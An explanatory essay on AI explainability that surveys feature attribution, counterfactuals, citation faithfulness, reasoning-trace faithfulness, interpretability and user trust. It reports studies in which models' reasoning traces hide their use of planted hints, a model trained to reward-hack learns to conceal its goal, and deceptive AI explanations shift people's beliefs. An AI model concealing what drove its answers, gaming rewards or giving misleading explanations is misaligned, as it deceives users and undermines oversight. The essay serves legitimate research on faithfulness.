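Feature attribution divides an output among the inputs that produced it. With the company's one-line formula this takes no effort, because each missed payment costs 15 points whatever else is true of the customer. It is harder when the inputs affect one another. Suppose the company replaces the formula with a neural network that gives each applicant a refusal score between 0 and 1, and refuses anyone who scores above 0.6. The new program also considers addresses, which the company flags in areas with many unpaid bills. The customer has both late payments and a flagged address, and scores 0.8. An analyst runs the program with and without each factor:

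| Late payments | Flagged address | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 |

Together, the two factors raise the score by 0.6. But late payments add 0.3 for a customer with an ordinary address and 0.5 for a customer with a flagged one, so it isn't obvious how much of the 0.6 they account for. Shapley values offer a way to decide. Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, devised them in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. The method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

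- Late payments add 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 if they come first and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 if they come second. Their share is the average, 0.4.
- The flagged address adds 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 if it comes first and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 if it comes second. Its share is 0.2.

The shares add up to 0.6, the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Shapley values always add up like this, which is much of their appeal, but they can hide how the factors combine. On their own, late payments add 0.3 and the address adds 0.1, or 0.4 together. The other 0.2 appears only when a customer has both, and the method splits it equally between them. A customer who saw only the two shares would not know that the combination mattered. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, note the same limitation in SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, and in the similar method LIME, because both assume that the inputs'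 effects simply add up.

The shares also depend on the starting point. The analyst compared this customer with someone who had neither factor. If the analyst instead compared the customer with applicants from the same street, who all have flagged addresses, the starting score would be 0.3. Late payments would then account for the entire rise of 0.5, and the address for none of it. Both calculations are correct, but a company embarrassed about flagging addresses would have a reason to publish the second. Calculating the shares exactly takes four runs of the program for two factors and over a million for 20, so software usually estimates them from a sample.

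The shares explain the score, which the scoring program produced. They don't explain the message about the refund, because its sentence about the fee came from the language model. To explain that sentence, the analyst would have to treat pieces of the conversation as the factors, for example by deleting the help page and measuring how far the probability of "refundable" falls. This can fail if the model has more than one way to reach the same answer. If it would have written "refundable" from memory without the page, deleting the page changes nothing, even if the model used it.

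### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. An analyst finds one by searching for small changes to the input that reverse the output. This customer's score would have been 0.3 without the late payments and 0.5 without the flagged address. Both scores are below the 0.6 threshold, so either change would have led to a contract. "We would have accepted you if you had paid on time" and "we would have accepted you at another address" are therefore both true.

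This is consistent with late payments having twice the Shapley share, because the shares concern the score and the counterfactuals concern the decision. If the company refused everyone with a score above 0.4, the shares would be the same, but the counterfactual about the address would be false, because a score of 0.5 would mean a refusal.

A company can mislead a customer with a true counterfactual by choosing which one to send. The sentence about late payments suggests that the customer is to blame, while the one about the address raises questions about discrimination. A customer who received only the first would not learn that a different address alone would have changed the decision. A counterfactual may also be useless as advice, since nobody can undo a late payment and few people would move house to get a phone contract. Still, it is more helpful for contesting the refusal than a share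 of 0.4, and the EU's Court of Justice has accepted it as a possible way to explain an automated decision.

Counterfactuals can also explain what a language model writes. *Position* (2026) describes them as pairs of slightly different inputs that lead to different behaviour, together with an account of the difference. The phone company might find that the chatbot writes "non-refundable" once someone corrects the help page. The company would have to repeat the test, because the software picks tokens partly at random. If the chatbot gets the fee wrong for one customer in five, it will still answer correctly four times out of five after a change that had no effect. Twenty correct answers in a row would be much better evidence, since they would occur only about 1% of the time if the change had no effect.

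A chatbot can also propose its own counterfactual, which a tester can check by making the proposed change and asking again. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used such consistency checks on several kinds of self-explanation. Whether the explanations passed depended heavily on the model and the dataset, so the paper concluded that people could not trust them in general.

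### Cited sources

Many chatbots cite the documents they retrieve, and the model writes the citation in the same way as the rest of the answer. A citation shows customers where they can check the answer, which is often what they need. If the phone company's chatbot had linked to a correct page about fees, the customer could have read that the company never refunds those fees.

A cited page has to support the claim it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with links. They then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of the links worked and over 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing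 best and GPT-5 Mini worst.

More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the proportion of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the problem.

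The low scores do not mean the other claims were false, because a claim also failed if the page did not mention it or if the AI model judging the results was uncertain. The test also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which lowers a model's score if the citation was meant only for the last one. Other tests give different figures. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy on one benchmark was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, while the best system on another reached only 65% for citation quality.

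A chatbot may also answer from what it learned in training and then cite a page that agrees, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call post-rationalisation. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, they describe such a citation as correct, because the page supports the statement, but unfaithful, because the model did not rely on the page. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

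Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models use the passages they retrieve. They took questions that a model had answered with a particular value, usually a date, replaced that value with a false one throughout the retrieved passages, and asked again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, but if it repeated the original, it must have relied on memory, since the passages no longer contained that value. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, at least 89% of those answers still included a citation.

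These were small open-weight models, and the rate depended on how far the new date was from the true one. When the new date was only two to five years off, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for one model and from 13.3% to 8.5% for another. The largest model often reported the altered date but objected that the source seemed wrong. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. It also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers, and found that this training had not made their citations more faithful.

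Checking the cited page does not reliably reveal that an answer came from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues tried the standard automated method, in which a second model judges whether a passage supports a claim, and it did no better than chance at identifying such answers. This was partly due to the checker, since a careful reader would have noticed that none of the passages in one model's 35 cases contained the date in the answer. In ordinary use, though, the page and the model's memory usually agree, and comparing them then cannot show which one produced the answer. Deleting each passage in turn to see whether the answer became less likely, as in feature attribution, did only slightly better than guessing for some models and moderately better for others.

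A correct citation is useful to the customer even if it is unfaithful, because the page still confirms the claim. Unfaithful citations are a bigger worry for the company, because if it changes its fee policy and updates the page, a chatbot that answers from memory may keep stating the old policy while linking to the page that contradicts it.

### Self-explanations and reasoning traces

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the chatbot. If the customer asks why it called the fee refundable, it might write "because our terms and conditions allow it". The chatbot produces this self-explanation after the answer, so the explanation cannot have influenced the answer and is at best an accurate report of how the chatbot reached it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model may give different answers and explanations each time it receives the same question, and that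 asking for an explanation can make its answers worse.

A chatbot writes its reasoning trace before its answer, and the trace can affect the answer because the model processes it along with the rest of the conversation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a trace as faithful if the information in the question has to pass through it to reach the answer. If the model can also produce the answer directly from the question, the trace may look sensible without representing the computation behind the answer.

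In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues devised several ways to check whether an answer depends on its trace. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises them. A tester can ask for an answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake into the trace, reword it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the model gives the same answer with filler, it didn't need the trace. The trace may still be true, since the model may have gone through the same steps internally, just as a person can truthfully write out working for a sum they could do in their head.

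Traces seem more reliable when the model needs them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two findings that support this, but also reports that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Traces can also leave out corrections. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without mentioning the error. Anyone who followed the written reasoning would get a different result from the model's.

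### Tests with planted hints

The best-known test of a trace is to plant a hint in the question and see whether the trace mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) attributes the method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023). They put misleading hints into prompts, for instance by arranging multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. The models tended to follow the hint, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning gave other reasons for the answers and did not mention the hint.

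Those models were not trained to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested two models that were. The researchers used multiple-choice questions from two standard exams for AI models, MMLU and GPQA, and six types of hint. According to Young, the hints include an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had previously chosen a certain answer, an answer key hidden in the question's formatting, and an answer supposedly obtained without permission. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint. If the hint changed the answer, they checked the trace for a statement that the model had used it.

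When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces disclosed this 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Unfaithful traces were longer on average than faithful ones, so length did not indicate faithfulness. Rewarding a model for correct answers made its traces somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints to earn rewards, their traces disclosed this less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that in similar tests, some models' output denied that the question contained a hint.

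Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified 69.7% of the traces in these cases as acknowledging that the hint had mattered. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hints more often.

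These faithfulness rates are rough and mean little without the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's test, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement. When Young instead judged acknowledgement by keyword matching followed by a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%.

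The acknowledgement rate in the traces was 79.4% for hints about answers obtained without permission, but only 53.9% for hints that cited an expert's opinion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to the model's own earlier answer. This is a bad sign for customer service, where a customer who writes "your colleague told me the fee was refundable" applies much the same pressure. The chatbot might agree because of that claim but not give it as the reason.

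Young also searched for keywords in the traces and in the final answers, which are what a customer normally reads. The table shows how often the traces and answers from some of the models mentioned the hint.

| Model | Trace mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
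| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. They may instead have been brief because the instructions asked them only to select an option, not to list everything that influenced them. Either way, someone who saw only the answers would miss most of the hints' influence.

### Evidence that self-explanations can be accurate

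Tests with hints only work if the model uses the hint, and newer models do so less often. Mayne and colleagues therefore tested self-explanations differently, on 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model diagnoses heart disease and says the patient's age was decisive, the observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

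Each model answered yes-or-no questions about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to resign, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a slightly different case from the same dataset, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

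If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%, which means the explanation removed 30% of their errors. A gain of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled them.

All 18 models had positive gains, from 11% to 36.5%, which is good evidence that self-explanations contain real information about how models decide. But about 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were badly wrong and led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the principle, though it sounded reasonable, could not have been the whole reason.

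A plausible explanation might help the predictors even if it reveals nothing about the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced the self-explanations with explanations by other models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families. The difference was consistent across all five families, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that other models' explanations lack. But the difference was small, and most of the gain came from the kind of reasons any capable model could have given.

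The test covered only questions with two possible answers, and the models had no obvious incentive to hide anything. Mayne and colleagues say that extending it to free text is an unsolved problem, so the phone company cannot use their figures to judge how far to believe its chatbot about the refund. The figures do suggest that a chatbot's reasons are useful clues, which the company can test by changing the help page or instruction that the chatbot cites.

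### Examining the network

Researchers can also look for the causes of an answer inside the network. This is difficult because a single unit usually serves several unrelated purposes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore built a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. For a given prompt, the researchers graphed which features had activated which others on the way to the answer, then tested the graph by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

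The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because changing it changed the answer as predicted. According to *ADAG* (2026), researchers have found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model.

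The same method showed that Claude added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, although when asked, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. On one route, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together these gave 95. The researchers found the same features when they traced the calculation in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, so Claude had not switched methods. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because models learn to explain by imitating explanations in their training text, but learn to add by a separate process that gives them no description of the method they learn. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and concluded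 that they also add differently from the schoolbook method, by representing numbers along a spiral and manipulating it.

Looking inside a model can also confirm that its explanation is true. When Anthropic asked Claude to solve a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features in the network for the square root of 64, the intermediate step in Claude's written reasoning. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. A reader with only the written reasoning could not have known which of these had happened.

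Examining a model's internal features may even reveal what it has learned to conceal. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude to earn high scores from a reward model, a program that rates outputs during training, by exploiting the reward model's known biases. They also penalised Claude for mentioning those biases, and it became reluctant to reveal its goal when asked. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented the biases and was active in all 100 of their test conversations.

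These examples are the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute model can also differ from the original, so a graph remains a hypothesis until an experiment on the original supports it. Not every finding has carried over to other models. One of the best known is that Claude picks a rhyming word before it starts a line of verse. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested this in open models and confirmed one of three component claims, but neither of the two needed to show planning. This does not refute the result for Claude, because the models and tools were different.

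For the phone company, this kind of analysis could at best show what in the model led to the word "refundable". The company would need the model's developer to do it, and the result might not be simple. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms at work in almost every prompt, some cooperating and some competing. A faithful account of the refund message could be a list of partial causes, such as a phrase on the help page, a general tendency to reassure customers and a memory of other companies' policies.

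### Training models to describe their own processing

If models explain themselves badly because they learned from human explanations, developers could train them on correct ones instead. Li, Guo and colleagues tried this with small open-weight models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). In one experiment, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. This showed them the hint's actual effect. They trained a copy of the model to predict, for new questions, whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer and what the new answer would be.

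Before training, the model got both parts right 8.9% of the time. It rarely reported that the hint had mattered, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint mattered in about half of them. After training, the copy was right 83.4% of the time. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached only 58.1% with the same training. The trained copy also did better at predicting what would happen if the researchers altered the original's internal activity, though its score there was lower, at 64%.

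Li and colleagues take the gap between the two models as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) disputes this. It argues that a model finds its own internal representations easier to interpret because another model must first learn to translate them, and that this advantage is a consequence of its design, not introspection in the psychological sense. The objection fits the experiments on internal activity well. The results with hints may have an even simpler explanation, which is that a copy knows the same facts as the original and so can tell which questions it would get wrong without help. Someone who only wants a true explanation does not need to settle the matter, because 83.4% is much better than 8.9% whatever the mechanism.

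A more practical worry is that a model's behaviour may change after the model has learned to describe that behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that models' behaviour shifted during training, but their explanations followed the new behaviour more closely than the outdated descriptions they were being trained on. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a model trained to do well on one measure of faithfulness may not improve on others. For example, a model that has learned to report the effect of "Hint: A" may still misreport why it told a customer that a fee was refundable. Li and colleagues themselves advise checking such self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

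A company choosing a model for its chatbot cannot easily find out how faithful the model's explanations are. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results for reasoning traces but measure and report them differently, and Google DeepMind does not systematically include them in its safety framework reports.

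## Whether explanations lead people to trust chatbots rightly

Customers cannot check whether a chatbot's explanation is faithful, but the explanation could still help them if it made them more likely to believe right answers and doubt wrong ones. Several groups of researchers have run experiments to test this.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude towards someone or something, and trustworthiness is whether they deserve it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks people often confuse the two. She values trust, and in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) cites Confucius' advice that a ruler who must choose between weapons, food and trust should give up trust last. But in *What ought we do?*, a Holberg Prize interview, she calls trustworthiness more important. Trust is only a response, and the hard part is aligning it with trustworthiness, so that people trust those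 who deserve it and mistrust those who don't.

The Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* applies this distinction to auditing and concludes that an audit is not worth having if it encourages trust in the untrustworthy. The same is true of explanations. If the phone company's chatbot gives such good reasons that more customers believe what it says about the fee, they trust the chatbot more without it having become more trustworthy.

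Calibrated trust means relying on a system where it is right and not where it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A customer who believes everything accepts 20 mistakes, and one who believes nothing rejects 80 correct answers. A third customer, who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right, is correct about the chatbot's overall accuracy but doesn't know which 20 answers to doubt. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) calls accepting a wrong answer *overreliance* and rejecting a right one *underreliance*. Most experiments measure reliance because it is easier to observe than trust.

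### How explanations are supposed to help

People often can't tell from an answer alone whether it is right. The argument for explanations is that they let people check the grounds for the answer. If the answer is wrong, the grounds will usually contain a flaw too, such as a false fact or a step that doesn't follow. People will notice the flaw and reject the answer, and if they find none, they will have better reason to accept it. The EU's disclosure rules are likewise meant to help users calibrate their trust.

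Experiments can test the premise that people notice the flaws. If they do, people who see a wrong answer with an explanation should accept it less often than people who see the same answer without one. Finding that explanations make people accept more right answers wouldn't be enough to support the premise, because explanations could have that effect by making every answer more convincing.

Many early experiments could not show whether explanations helped people notice an AI's mistakes or only led them to copy it more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked at studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that the AI alone was more accurate than the people it helped. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI was right 87% of the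 time by itself. Anything that led people to copy the AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they noticed its mistakes.

### Experiments before chatbots

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the program were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to either judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or answer questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone. The others saw the program's recommendation and its confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the program, a form of feature attribution. For the law school questions, it was a short written argument.

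On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the program 84%. People who saw its recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and people who also saw an explanation of the recommendation 88%. The advice helped, but the researchers detected no further benefit from the explanation, and they found the same on the other two tasks. For the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the recommendation made people more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the program was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most people could spot the program's mistakes about books for themselves, and so learned to rely on it less.

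An explanation may win trust even if it has no content. Social psychologists had found that people are more likely to agree to a request if it comes with a reason, even one that conveys no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 30 people with a prototype that gave nutrition advice. One group got no explanations, one got real ones and one got empty ones. The empty explanations drew about as much trust as the real ones, though with so few people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

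In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues report a contrary result. They tested "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but are unfaithful, on people deciding whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the program's advice when it gave a bogus explanation than when it gave none. Participants tended to rely on their own intuition, which is probably easier when judging pop songs than nutrition.

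Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations in earlier experiments took too much work to check. They argue that people choose, not always consciously, between doing a task themselves, checking the AI's answer and simply accepting it, and that an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth doing. They tested this in five experiments in which 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong about one time in five. As an explanation, it highlighted a path to that exit, and the path passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

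The highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Searching a maze of that size takes a long time, while checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is fairly quick. When the explanation instead gave the route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who had no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze.

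These results show that people can use explanations to catch mistakes if checking is easy and they have a reason to do it. Anyone can see that a line has crossed a wall, even without knowing the right route, but a mistake in a chatbot's answer is usually not visible in this way, since a false sentence about a refund policy looks just like a true one.

### Explanations written by chatbots

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the kind of explanation that chatbots usually give, a paragraph of supporting details that may or may not be faithful. In the study, 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time, which the participants did not know. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how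 often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong, and the researchers reported no significant difference between the two increases. The 4.6-point increase is small enough to be partly chance, but if people had noticed the flaws in the explanations, agreement with wrong answers should have fallen.

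Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave only a wrong answer, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 27.6% when the wrong answer came with an explanation. Asking again is one of the easiest ways to expose a chatbot's mistake. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One of them noticed that it had given two different years for Tesla's first car, questioned it further and reached the right answer.

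A company could easily mistake this effect for a success. In the experiment, people were right 44.5% of the time with bare answers and 47.7% with explanations. Today's chatbots are right far more often than Theta was, so a more realistic case is one in which Theta was right 90% of the time. If people had behaved the same way in that case, these figures would have been 62.7% and 72.1%. A company seeing this improvement might conclude that explanations help customers judge the chatbot, although customers would be accepting more of its mistakes than with bare answers.

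The length of an explanation has a similar effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely it was that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were correct. They also calculated each model's own confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. They then measured how often confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one when one of each was picked at random. Guessing would score 50%. The models' confidence scored between 75% and 78%, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% or 60%. The models' probabilities therefore held information about their likely mistakes that their explanations did not convey.

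In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when the chatbot gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", a difference that could easily be due to chance.

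*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on explanations that argue for something false. In it, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then change their ratings. Some saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. The feedback was sometimes deceptive, meaning that it called a true headline false or a false one true.

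A deceptive verdict alone lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by another 0.72. For false headlines, the verdict raised belief by 0.71 points and the reason by another 0.32. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably better at resisting the deception. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, but the researchers had not preregistered this comparison. The difference may partly arise because an honest explanation can do little to raise the rating of someone who already believes a true headline. The researchers had filtered GPT-3's output for quality, so the average chatbot explanation of the time may have been less persuasive than those tested.

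### Sources, contradictions and stated uncertainty

Links to sources were more useful than explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. On their own, links raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Calibrated trust requires both changes, though people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

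The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Onweller and colleagues found that chatbots' citations are often worse. A bad link could do harm because people may take its presence as a sign of quality without opening it. Even with Kim and colleagues' good links, people who received a wrong answer with sources were more confident in their own final answer than people who received one without (5.43 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale).

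Adding an explanation alongside the sources raised agreement with wrong answers again, from 68.2% to 76.9%. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting the sources or placing them above the explanation. For the phone company, this might mean a one-sentence answer about the fee with a link to the price list beside it. Customers would have less to read and could easily check the answer.

People were also more cautious when an explanation visibly contradicted itself, as three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.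 But Danry and colleagues also found that explanations were less persuasive when their conclusions did not follow logically, which makes it more likely that the contradictions themselves mattered.

Contradictions are of little use if nobody notices them. Theta's explanations were under 180 words, but in a longer answer the two population figures might be several screens apart. Kim and colleagues propose that software could detect and highlight contradictions. Customers can also look for contradictions between answers by asking the same question in two separate conversations. If the phone company's chatbot gets the fee wrong at random one time in five, the two answers will disagree about a third of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32) and both be wrong only 4% of the time. Asking twice doesn't work if the chatbot is using an outdated page, because it will probably make the same mistake both times.

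A chatbot can also state how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure", and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. The researchers then selected the cases where the wording matched the model's actual confidence. In these, people were better at estimating how accurate the answers were and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

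But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. The questions needed specialist knowledge that most participants lacked, and when they overruled the chatbot, they were right only 33% of the time. A warning gave them reason to doubt the answer but no way to find a better one. The phone company's customer is in a better position, because they can check a doubtful answer about the fee by calling the company before paying.

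Stated uncertainty helps only if it reflects the chatbot's real chance of being right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercially available models' confidence was higher than their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A customer with an unusual question about fees is therefore more likely to get a confident wrong answer than one with a simple question. A company can partly correct this by adjusting the confidence scores using examples with known answers, as Bansal and colleagues did with their program's scores for reviews. The phone company could use old questions about fees.

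### Whether better explanations would do better

The problem does not seem to be limited to bad explanations. People in Bansal and colleagues' pilot study had asked for better ones, so one of the researchers chose the most convincing phrases in each review by hand. More people found these explanations useful, but their decisions were not significantly better. The explanations for the law school questions were also written by people, with help from a test preparation book, and they did no better.

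But these explanations were better mainly because they were more convincing. For the law school questions, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. If a program recommends a wrong answer, a more skilful argument for that answer is unlikely to help people reject it. The experiment shows that improving the writing isn't enough, but leaves open whether a different kind of explanation would work.

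The maze experiments are the best evidence for the objection, since some explanations did help people catch mistakes. They also show that an accurate explanation isn't enough. The written directions and the highlighted line described the same route, but only the line reduced overreliance, because people could check it at a glance.

Readers are also poor judges of which explanations are good. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people rated on a seven-point scale how well each answer was justified. When the answer came with an explanation and no sources, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. The contradictory explanations, though worse, led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Developers who choose explanations by asking users which ones they like may therefore choose ones that make mistakes harder to notice.

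None of the three chatbot experiments tested explanations that the researchers knew to be faithful to how the chatbot reached its answer, so faithful explanations might still work better. But people may not recognise which explanations are faithful. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud sessions, nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's supporting details were at least partly faithful.

Whether a faithful explanation would have helped the phone company's customer depends on what caused the mistake. The explanation "I found no page about fees, so I guessed" would have put almost anyone off paying. But if the chatbot had relied on an outdated help page, "our help page says the fee is refundable" would have been just as faithful, and the customer would have had good reason to believe it. A faithful explanation helps customers spot a mistake only if they can see that the chatbot's reason is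 weak or can easily check it.

The objection therefore applies only to explanations that make an answer easier to check or reveal that its basis is weak, and does not support the general claim that people trust a chatbot more appropriately once it gives reasons. A company can test its explanations by showing customers a mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without the explanations, and counting how many of the wrong ones they believe. If customers believe more wrong answers when given the explanations, the explanations are making their trust less appropriate, even if customers like them.
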